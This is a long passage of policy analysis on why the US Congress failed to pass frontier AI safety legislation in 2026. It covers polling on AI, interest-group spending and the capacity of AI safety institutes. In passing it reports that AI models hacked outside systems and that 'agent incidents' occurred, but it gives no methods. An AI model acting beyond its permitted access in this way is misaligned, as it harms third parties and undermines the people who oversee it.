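The calendar is probably the weakest explanation for Congress's inaction on AI, though many politicians pointed to it. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess that ran past the election, and the Senate had little time for votes. But the Senate still passed two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Congress can also move within days when it wants to, as it did with the 2008 bank rescue. The recess was also partly a choice, because Johnson had already signalled that the House would take no action on AI before leaving. Nor can the calendar explain the inaction since the election. In December, AI bills were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress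 With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

Disagreement over content was the most visible obstacle. It surfaced within a day of the first optimistic report, and Cruz blamed it for the standstill. Cruz said Warner's bill also failed over content, and his main objection was to who would hold the power.

Preemption was only part of that disagreement. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and some safety advocates disliked the FRONTIER Act because of its three-year preemption. Dropping preemption might have won them over, but it could easily have lost Cruz, who wanted a federal bill partly because it would replace the state laws. Preemption looks more like a concession Democrats would have to make in a deal than a separate obstacle, and the unresolved question was how strong a federal standard they would get in return. Negotiators can often settle that sort of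 question if they have enough time and some reason to compromise.

Trump's opposition gave Republicans less reason to compromise. The talks continued after his posts, with Thune and Cruz still working on their bill. But overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Johnson seemed unlikely to let the House vote on a bill the president disliked. A Republican senator who conceded something to Klobuchar would therefore have risked annoying the president for a bill that might never become law.

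The content dispute stopped the bill first, then, and presidential opposition would probably have stopped it later.

A single failure can't establish how much each obstacle mattered, because all of them were present at once. There is no comparison case in which the same incidents happened under a president who favoured regulation, or a year away from an election. The accounts of the private talks also come mostly from the participants, who had reasons to blame the other party or a lack of time. The episode also provides little evidence of what Congress would do after an AI disaster that killed people. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, wanted the Senate to come back before the election if a catastrophe happened, but none did, so it is unknown whether the Senate would have returned.

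### Did the accord release the pressure?

Some evidence suggests that the accord eased the pressure on Congress to legislate. When reporters asked Johnson about legislation on 29 September, he praised the industry's statement of principles and committed to no bill. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the accord as completing the job, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only a start.

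The timing counts against the strong version of this reading. Everett and Gold reported the standstill before five in the morning, hours before the signing, and Johnson had already been recommending self-regulation for two weeks. The accord might still have had an effect before it was signed. Johnson announced on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, and Republicans could have decided to wait for the outcome. More likely, the accord gave leaders who already opposed a law something to cite during the campaign.

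If the accord was meant to calm public concern about AI, it didn't work for long. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. After the election, Sanders said that AI had been a major campaign issue across the country.

### The Congress that opens in January

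Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterms and will take over in January 2027. This is a typical change in Kingdon's politics stream, and it gives some support to the reading that the policy window moved rather than closed. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote, so Johnson and Cruz will lose much of their power to keep a bill off the agenda.

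Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate, where most legislation requires 60, and Trump can still veto bills. The election therefore removed one obstacle and left the others roughly unchanged. It may even have made a deal on preemption harder to reach, if Democrats now feel they can hold out for a stronger federal standard and Republicans see less reason to agree to one.

Members started positioning themselves before January. On 19 November the House proposals included a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan and an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so any that don't pass by early January have to start again. Drafting during the lame-duck session is still useful because sponsors can reintroduce the same text.

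Whether Congress needs a new committee is also in dispute. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Ted Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee in the House before the election. A dedicated committee could build expertise and stop bills from stalling between the committees that now share the subject. But it would need members and staff before it could do much, and existing committees rarely like giving up jurisdiction. The atomic energy committee, which Congress abolished in 1977, is also a mixed precedent. It had unusual power over nuclear legislation and became one of the institutions that protected the industry during the quiet decades that Baumgartner and Jones describe.

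A smaller step has met less resistance. Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is an informal group with no power to amend a bill or send it to the floor, but it can give members of both parties a place to negotiate a bill's text. Whitesides says that Washington too often treats the choice as one between doing nothing and banning AI. His position differs from that of Sanders and Slotkin, who have called for a pause, so Democrats will have to settle part of the argument over what a bill should contain among themselves.

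Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, doubts that any of this will matter. He argues that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund the politicians who pass them, and he doesn't expect Congress to act against its donors. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert who spoke to Newsweek, sees bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reporting. Both could be right if Congress passes a law that the largest companies can easily accept.

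By 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) had reported on Democrats' plans, but no federal statute on frontier AI had followed the September talks. That isn't yet strong evidence of failure, because three weeks in September was a short time compared with how long earlier bipartisan laws took. Solender's examples of such laws after the shocks of 2020 and early 2021 include the infrastructure act, passed in November 2021, and the semiconductor act, passed in July 2022.

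The claim that the window moved should still be falsifiable. A committee vote on a serious bill in the first half of 2027 would support it. If the new majority holds hearings, argues about committees and reaches the summer without a markup, Downs's account of fading interest will seem more accurate.

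## How public opinion and values change what governments can do

As the Senate's AI talks were falling apart in late September 2026, polls found large majorities for the sort of law senators couldn't agree on. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Two days after the interviews ended, one senator's objection stopped Warner's bill. Senators can ignore a majority this large fairly safely if most of the people who support the policy will vote on other issues.

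### Opinion, salience and values

Opinion is the side people take on an issue. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with others. Values are what they think is worth protecting, such as jobs, privacy or human control over machines.

A nurse might think AI is moving too fast, vote based on food prices, and believe that a person should always make the final decision about a patient. A pollster who asks her about the pace of AI learns her opinion, but not what decides her vote or what she values. A candidate who wants her vote will talk about food prices. She may care far more about a bill requiring a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis than about one on training runs, because the first bill protects something she values.

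The public influences policy most simply by voting. A legislator loses her seat only if enough voters disagree with her on an issue and care enough about it to switch, so salience matters as well as opinion. Public opinion also affects policy through parties, which take up an issue when they expect to gain from it. Their supporters then tend to adopt the party's position, so a party can change opinion as well as follow it. There are signs of a partisan split on AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. Because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, support that comes mainly from one party's voters helps a bill less than the same amount of support spread across both.

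Officials also act on guesses about what voters will think later, which the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion. A legislator may worry less about today's polls than about the advertisement an opponent would run after a disaster. In spring 2026, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters in the midterms. When staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 percent picked AI and data centres, and 93 percent picked inflation and the cost of living.

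Values affect policy more slowly than public opinion does. They influence which proposals people find acceptable, and they can persist even when people change their minds about a particular bill.

### What Americans wanted in 2026

In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. On almost the same days, Quinnipiac asked 1,202 adults what AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

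One part of the AP-NORC poll comes close to measuring values. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But people rated each goal separately, so the poll can't show what they would give up for any of them. According to *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026), 81 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation, yet 69 percent also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

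In a separate poll, Fox News did make voters choose, and eight in 10 preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. Voters split over who should regulate AI, much the same question the senators had got stuck on. Twenty-eight percent chose the tech industry itself, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress.

Answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac found 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found 41 percent concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, will end the human race. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent could honestly report concern to Quinnipiac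 and still tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33 percent), which may favour rules on misuse over rules on loss of control.

To check how much wording matters more generally, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples, leaving out the many online polls that anyone can join. Wording affected the results a good deal, but more people were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys. When Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer.

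Americans are unusual in feeling negative about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Politicians in most of those countries may face quite different pressure from politicians in the United States.

### How much they cared

Gallup regularly asks Americans the open-ended question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July 2026, fewer than half a percent named advancing computers or technology, and Gallup (2026) had recorded no more than 1 percent in any month that year. In April, 13 percent named the economy in general and 11 percent named the cost of living.

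The question probably understates concern about AI, because a worker afraid of losing her job to it may answer "jobs". Other measures were still low. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it in their top two (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

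All of these figures predate the September hacks and resignation. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that by late October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported just before the vote that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. These findings are in tension with Sanders's claim that AI had been a major campaign issue everywhere.

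Both could be partly true if voters noticed AI's effects through their electricity bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 percent named job loss. Many candidates from both parties ran against AI expansion. But winning by opposing a data centre doesn't commit a member of Congress to supporting safety tests for frontier models.

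Voters haven't settled which party they trust on AI either. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), registered voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 42 percent to 29, and 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. AP-NORC found the parties almost level, at 23 and 21 percent, with 39 percent trusting neither. The two polls probably differ mostly because of how they asked the question, since Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. Even so, 16 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 6 percent or fewer on each of the six other issues.

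### What has changed since 2023

Pollsters have asked only a few AI questions often enough to show a trend. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* and Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) report Quinnipiac's earlier figures. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's earlier figures.

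| Question | Pollster | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew | 37% (2021), 52% (2023), 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% (2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| AI may make my own job obsolete | Quinnipiac | 21% (2025), 30% (March 2026) |
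| Technology may make my own job obsolete | Gallup (workers) | 20% (2025), 27% (2026) |
| Would oppose a data centre in my community | Quinnipiac | 65% (March 2026), 72% (September 2026) |

In Pew's polling, concern about AI jumped between 2021 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since. But in Quinnipiac's polls, more people expected AI to harm their daily lives and reduce jobs in March 2026 than in 2025, and opposition to local data centres rose between March and September.

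September's events don't seem to have made people more hostile to AI. The share expecting more harm than good was about the same in September as in March. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent held that view in February, and AP-NORC found 64 percent seven months later, though with different wording. So the burst of activity in Congress probably came more from attention to AI than from any change in voters' views.

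### The thermostat

Suppose Congress does pass a safety law in 2027. Would the public then want a stricter one? The political scientist Christopher Wlezien offered a way to think about this in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), a study of American views on government spending. People tend to judge policy relative to what they already have. If P* is the amount of a policy that someone wants and P is the amount that exists, their demand for more is

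R = P* − P

When government supplies more of a policy, public demand for more falls, as a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm enough. Wlezien found this pattern in defence spending, where support for further increases fell after the budget grew.

Five hypothetical voters rate how strict AI law should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and they choose 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. If the law stands at 10, all five want it stricter. A first statute raises it to 45. Now three want it stricter and two think it has gone too far, so support for more regulation has dropped from 100 percent to 60 percent even though nobody has changed their mind. If a second statute raised it to 55, only two would still want it stricter.

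Campaigners who treat today's 86 percent as support they can use twice may therefore be disappointed.

Unlike defence spending, AI rules may protect people less as models improve, even if nobody repeals them. That would lower the effective value of P, which could help a second law pass. An accident can also help by raising P*. If all five voters moved up by 20 points after a cyberattack, four of them would want more than the first statute provides.

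The thermostat also works only if people notice the policy. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found the response clearest on issues that people care about. Most Americans have probably never heard of California's SB 53, so it's unlikely to have reduced their demand for a federal law. A White House ceremony might reduce demand while adding very little policy. The September polls can't show whether the voluntary accord reduced demand, because both pollsters finished interviewing before the companies signed it.

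A better test would be to repeat an older survey question after Congress passes an AI law. In 2024, 58 percent of Pew's respondents leaned towards thinking there was too little AI regulation and 21 percent towards too much, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*. If that gap narrowed sharply after the law passed, it would be decent evidence that public opinion works like a thermostat, with demand for regulation falling as regulation increases.

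Salience can also fall. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, 55 percent of American voters told pollsters that gun policy was extremely important to their vote. Congress passed a gun violence law in June, and four months after the first poll, Gallup (2022) found that the share had fallen by 17 points. The law may have satisfied some people, but Downs's account of fading attention would predict much the same drop without any law.

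### How far opinion moves policy

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Where policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, and more often when the shift in opinion was large. This doesn't establish that opinion caused the policy changes, since a popular president can move both.

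Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were much more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. Once they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and organised interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no independent effect on adoption. Even when about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time.

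Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same things. In 2017, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined 185 of these proposals on which the two groups disagreed and found that the rich got their way 53 percent of the time. That is a much smaller advantage than the headline result suggests, though we can infer little from it about business groups, which had their own effect in Gilens and Page's study.

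Salience may explain some of the disagreement. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that companies do best when few voters are watching, because politicians then depend on the companies' expertise and have little to gain from opposing them. This seems to describe much AI law well. Voters may notice whether Congress passes a safety bill, but very few will follow an argument over whether the compute threshold should count fine-tuning.

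Money also tends to be more effective at blocking policy changes than at producing them. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Most often, policy stayed the same. This tendency helps AI companies block a new federal duty, but it favors the defenders of state law when companies seek preemption, because preemption is also a change.

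### The industry's election money

AI companies and investors have nevertheless spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly and was running for Congress. Whatever the result of his race, other state legislators can see that sponsoring such a bill might draw well-funded opposition.

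The AI industry isn't united on regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Newsweek reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after the election that he would push for strong guardrails at both state and federal level. Early funding still heavily favoured opponents of regulation. A company that backs regulation may also prefer rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

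Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a group of cryptocurrency committees that spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. Many of Fairshake's advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency. When few people base their vote on an issue, a committee can attack its opponents over something else, and the politicians will still understand why. Such spending may become less effective if AI becomes more important to voters, because they would start asking who paid for the advertisements.

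### Where attitudes might go over decades

Some people expect the public to turn against restraint as it comes to depend on AI. They argue that once someone relies on AI for medical advice, schoolwork and her job, a pause starts to look like a threat. Cars are a suggestive precedent. *Fighting Traffic* (2008), by the historian Peter Norton, describes a 1923 Cincinnati petition, with more than 42,000 signatures, for a device that would shut off a car's engine above 25 miles an hour. The motor industry campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. A few decades later, when most families needed a car, few politicians would have risked proposing it.

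So far, though, use and worry have grown together. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37 percent to more than half in a year, while more Americans came to expect harm. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter of adults use chatbots every day, yet more people expect AI to harm society than to help it, and younger adults are sceptical too. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) reports that Gallup found more fear in wealthy countries with many daily users, though wealth alone might explain that.

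The dependence argument could still hold despite this evidence, because people can resent something they wouldn't give up. Few pollsters ask whether people would support slowing AI down if it meant a personal loss. The Politico poll did ask whether people would support expansion if it meant higher bills. Support for a local data centre was 37 percent, but fell to 23 percent if the centre added $5 to the monthly energy bill and to 12 percent if it added $50. Support for restraint could be just as sensitive if restraint meant losing a cheap tutor or a new cancer drug. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as optimistic about AI's scientific advances and wanting to slow its development rather than stop it.

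Large job losses could push the other way. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that voters in April 2026 already thought, by 56 percent to 21, that AI hurt American job creation. But people who lose work to a machine don't necessarily blame the machine. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found in 2021 that western European workers more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right, whose campaigns were mostly about immigration and national identity. An unemployed accountant might demand a tax on AI companies, a guaranteed income or fewer foreign workers, and have no interest in model evaluations.

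Technologies have changed what people think is right, sometimes making them more accepting and sometimes less. Many Americans were uneasy about creating a child in a laboratory before the first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978. By 2024, 82 percent told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable. Opinion turned against DDT. The chemist who discovered that it kills insects won a Nobel Prize in 1948, but the United States banned most uses of it in 1972, after people had learned that it harmed wildlife. Some effects last far longer. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), found less equal attitudes towards women among people whose ancestors farmed with the plough, which favoured men's strength. They found this even among the children of immigrants who had left those societies.

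Such cases show that values can change, but they are poor guides to how values will change next, because historians choose them knowing how they ended. In a study published by the Forecasting Collaborative in 2023, teams of social scientists predicted measures such as political polarisation and life satisfaction a year ahead, and on average they did no better than simple statistical models. Predicting what people will want from AI in 2045 is much harder, and AI may itself influence what they want by changing how they work and whom they talk to. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution about fixing the values of 2026 in institutions that later voters can't easily change.

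## Institutional capacity and the case for building it first

Even when voters get the law they want, a public body needs the institutional capacity to carry it out. For frontier AI, this means money, expert staff, secure access to models, information from companies, and legal powers. A government can find the money in weeks but may need years for the rest, so an agency that starts from nothing after a disaster will probably lack whatever takes longest to build.

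### The parts of capacity

The British science ministry budgeted £60 million a year for the UK's AI Security Institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026, after the incidents with hacking agents, the government added £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously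 for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thought this was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know what the job would cost. The authorisation would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to approve the money separately.

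Few people in Washington seem to openly oppose a bigger budget for the centre. Even the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The increase may have broad support without being anyone's top priority.

Expert staff take longer to hire. UK AISI opened in November 2023 and lists more than 100 technical staff, with experience at leading companies, universities and nonprofits. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that private pay can be orders of magnitude higher than a government salary. In the EU, slow hiring procedures and pressure to balance nationalities add to the difficulty. The American bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

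Experts then need tests to run. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, announced a partnership with the American centre in February 2025, and they published their first test in October 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The test, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and measures how much a model would help a novice. Scale tried it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale and the centre probably spent some of those twenty months agreeing what to test, so the next test may be quicker.

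Secure access means being able to study a model, often before release, without leaking it. The British institute depends on the companies' goodwill for this because it has no power to compel them. In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. As a result, the institute lost access it had spent nearly three years earning. It regained that access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

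A regulator has to learn from the company what went wrong in testing, how staff use unreleased models, and who could steal the weights, because examining the model won't reveal these things. Companies may volunteer this information, but they can also stop sharing it.

Legal powers usually take the longest to obtain. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. The EU AI Office can now demand access to a model, which neither the British nor the American body can do, but it is understaffed. In 2025 the Commission counted a little over 125 people in the Office, and only one of its original five units worked on AI safety. Pour Demain had recommended 160 people for general-purpose models alone.

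### The pacing problem

Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than law. A legislature has to notice a problem and agree on a text, an agency has to write the detailed rules, and companies may then challenge them in court. Each step can take a year or more.

A law may be out of date by the time it passes. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and Winter and Bullock argue that the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. A regulator's knowledge can also go out of date. A test that takes twenty months to arrive may have been planned around models that few people still use.

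People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Winter and Bullock cite the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade kept forecasting that the growth of solar power would level off, even as the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year. In addition, AI developers don't always know what their own models can do.

The pacing problem could be a reason for legislators to start writing rules now, because law is slow, or to wait, because the technology may make those rules obsolete. Winter and Bullock would start building institutions early and wait to write most of the rules.

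### Radical optionality

Optionality is the range of policies a government could still carry out later if it chose to. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
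2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until transformative AI exists.

The first and third assumptions imply that governments may well have to regulate, and the second implies that they can't yet know how. The fourth makes preparation urgent, because if it were false, a government could wait for better information and then hire people. The record of the three public bodies suggests that the fourth assumption is true of at least staff and legal powers.

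Winter and Bullock's proposal is radical because it asks governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on readiness. They argue that a 5 percent chance of improving the most important invention in history would easily justify a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted.

This depends on how large the improvement is. Suppose that a good transition is worth $10 trillion more than a bad one. A programme has a 5 percent chance of working, and if it works, it secures a thousandth of that value. Its expected benefit is

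0.05 × 0.001 × $10 trillion = $500 million

On these invented numbers, the $100 million that Obernolte proposed is well worth spending, but a $5 billion programme would cost more than it is worth. Staff may be a tighter limit than money, because an agency that can't find fifty suitable people won't find them by doubling its budget. Political capital is also limited, so a senator who uses up favours to fund an agency has fewer left for anything else.

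Winter and Bullock's measures are cheaper than this language suggests, and most would cost taxpayers rather than developers.

| Measure | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Require developers to give sensitive safety information to an agency |
| Transparency | Require developers to publish what they can without revealing trade secrets |
| Audits | Have independent or government auditors check companies' safety plans |
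| Whistleblower protection | Protect staff who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law |
| Information sharing | Build secure channels between agencies, companies and allied countries |
| Flexible rules and definitions | Let an agency update who is covered, and use rules that begin only on a stated trigger |
| Evaluations | Test models directly and subsidise outside evaluators |
| Security | Set voluntary standards for protecting model weights and research secrets |
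| Hiring | Pay more, hire faster and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies |
| Limits on preemption | Leave state laws alone until a federal rule is ready to replace them |

Reporting requirements can be light. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

The argument for flexible definitions is that fixed ones go out of date quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. An agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature can, but giving it that power moves an important decision away from elected representatives. Winter and Bullock accept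 this as a real drawback and say narrow delegation and close oversight should limit it.

### Why information comes before audits

In this scheme, a government adds audits only once reporting and transparency rules are working. An auditor has to judge whether a company's safety plan is good enough and whether the company is following it. She can't check compliance with an unwritten plan, and it's hard to judge a plan's quality without other companies' plans for comparison and some record of which precautions failed.

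The agency also needs practice. Officials who have spent two years handling confidential reports should be better at protecting trade secrets than officials who start with an audit. Audits burden companies more than reports do, though Winter and Bullock think the burden is still fairly small, and some developers have asked for audits.

The drawback of this order is that officials have to rely on unverified reports in the meantime. A company could leave out its worst test result, and the agency might never find out. Whistleblower protection helps because an employee can report what the company omitted, which is a good reason to adopt it alongside the first reporting rules rather than after them.

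### Whether the capacity will last

An agency built in 2026 may not exist or be independent by the time it is needed. At the American centre, CAISI, officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director has run the centre since. ABC News reported that two former officials told the Associated Press the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the centre could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being close to the president might bring it more money.

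In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely some AI systems performed. The centre still publishes other work. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, could also happen more quietly. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government, and one of the centre's tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. The centre also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, which gives it some reason to avoid antagonising a company over one model when it needs that company's permission to see the next.

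Winter and Bullock's remedy is to put the centre into law, fund it properly and have elected officials oversee it. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish but wouldn't necessarily protect its independence, because the White House is one of the overseers they have in mind. Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument in July, and one reader replied by pointing to a Supreme Court ruling in June that lets the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. After that ruling, making a new AI agency formally independent may achieve little.

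The British institute is a more encouraging case. On 29 November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), and he wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. A new office seems unlikely to produce advice that a prime minister would use this way.

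### Learning to regulate without regulating

A regulator's staff can learn to test models, read incident reports and keep secrets while the rules are still light, because these skills don't require the power to forbid anything. Winter and Bullock rely on this point when they describe evaluations as training for the agency as well as a source of information.

Regulators seem to learn other skills only through enforcement, such as deciding that a model isn't safe enough, defending that decision in court, and dealing with a company that has lost money because of it. If a regulator has only ever asked companies to cooperate, they may stop cooperating the first time it says no to one of them. Companies also learn from enforcement how much evidence the regulator will accept as sufficient.

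The AI Office had a year in which companies' duties were binding but penalties did not yet apply, which may be a reasonable compromise. The staff were therefore discussing actual compliance, but an early mistake couldn't lead to a fine. A government could do something similar by giving an agency a few modest enforcement powers from the start, such as penalties for late incident reports.

### Does "light now" become "light for good"?

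Winter and Bullock favour light rules until it is clear that more is necessary, but they don't define when that would be. Another of Bullock's readers said the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. If officials don't agree on an answer in advance, an agency's backers can always say that the evidence isn't strong enough yet. Conditional rules would help, because legislators would have to name the trigger beforehand.

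Winter and Bullock expect that if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing, a strong response could become politically inevitable. Congress's inaction in autumn 2026 counts a little against this, though most of the dangers had not yet appeared by then. A light law could also reduce the demand for a stricter one, as the thermostat model predicts.

After the agent incidents, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on American law and policy, said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and a government ready to respond before the next major incident. These demands go beyond the status quo, but they mostly concern information and readiness, and none would stop a company from training or releasing a model.

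### The case for binding rules at once

Someone can accept all four of Winter and Bullock's assumptions and still want binding rules immediately. If building a regulator takes years and transformative AI might arrive within ten, building it before passing the rules could take too long. The evidence that settles the argument might itself be a catastrophe. A binding law may also build capacity faster than preparation does, because it gives an agency a deadline and a reason to hire.

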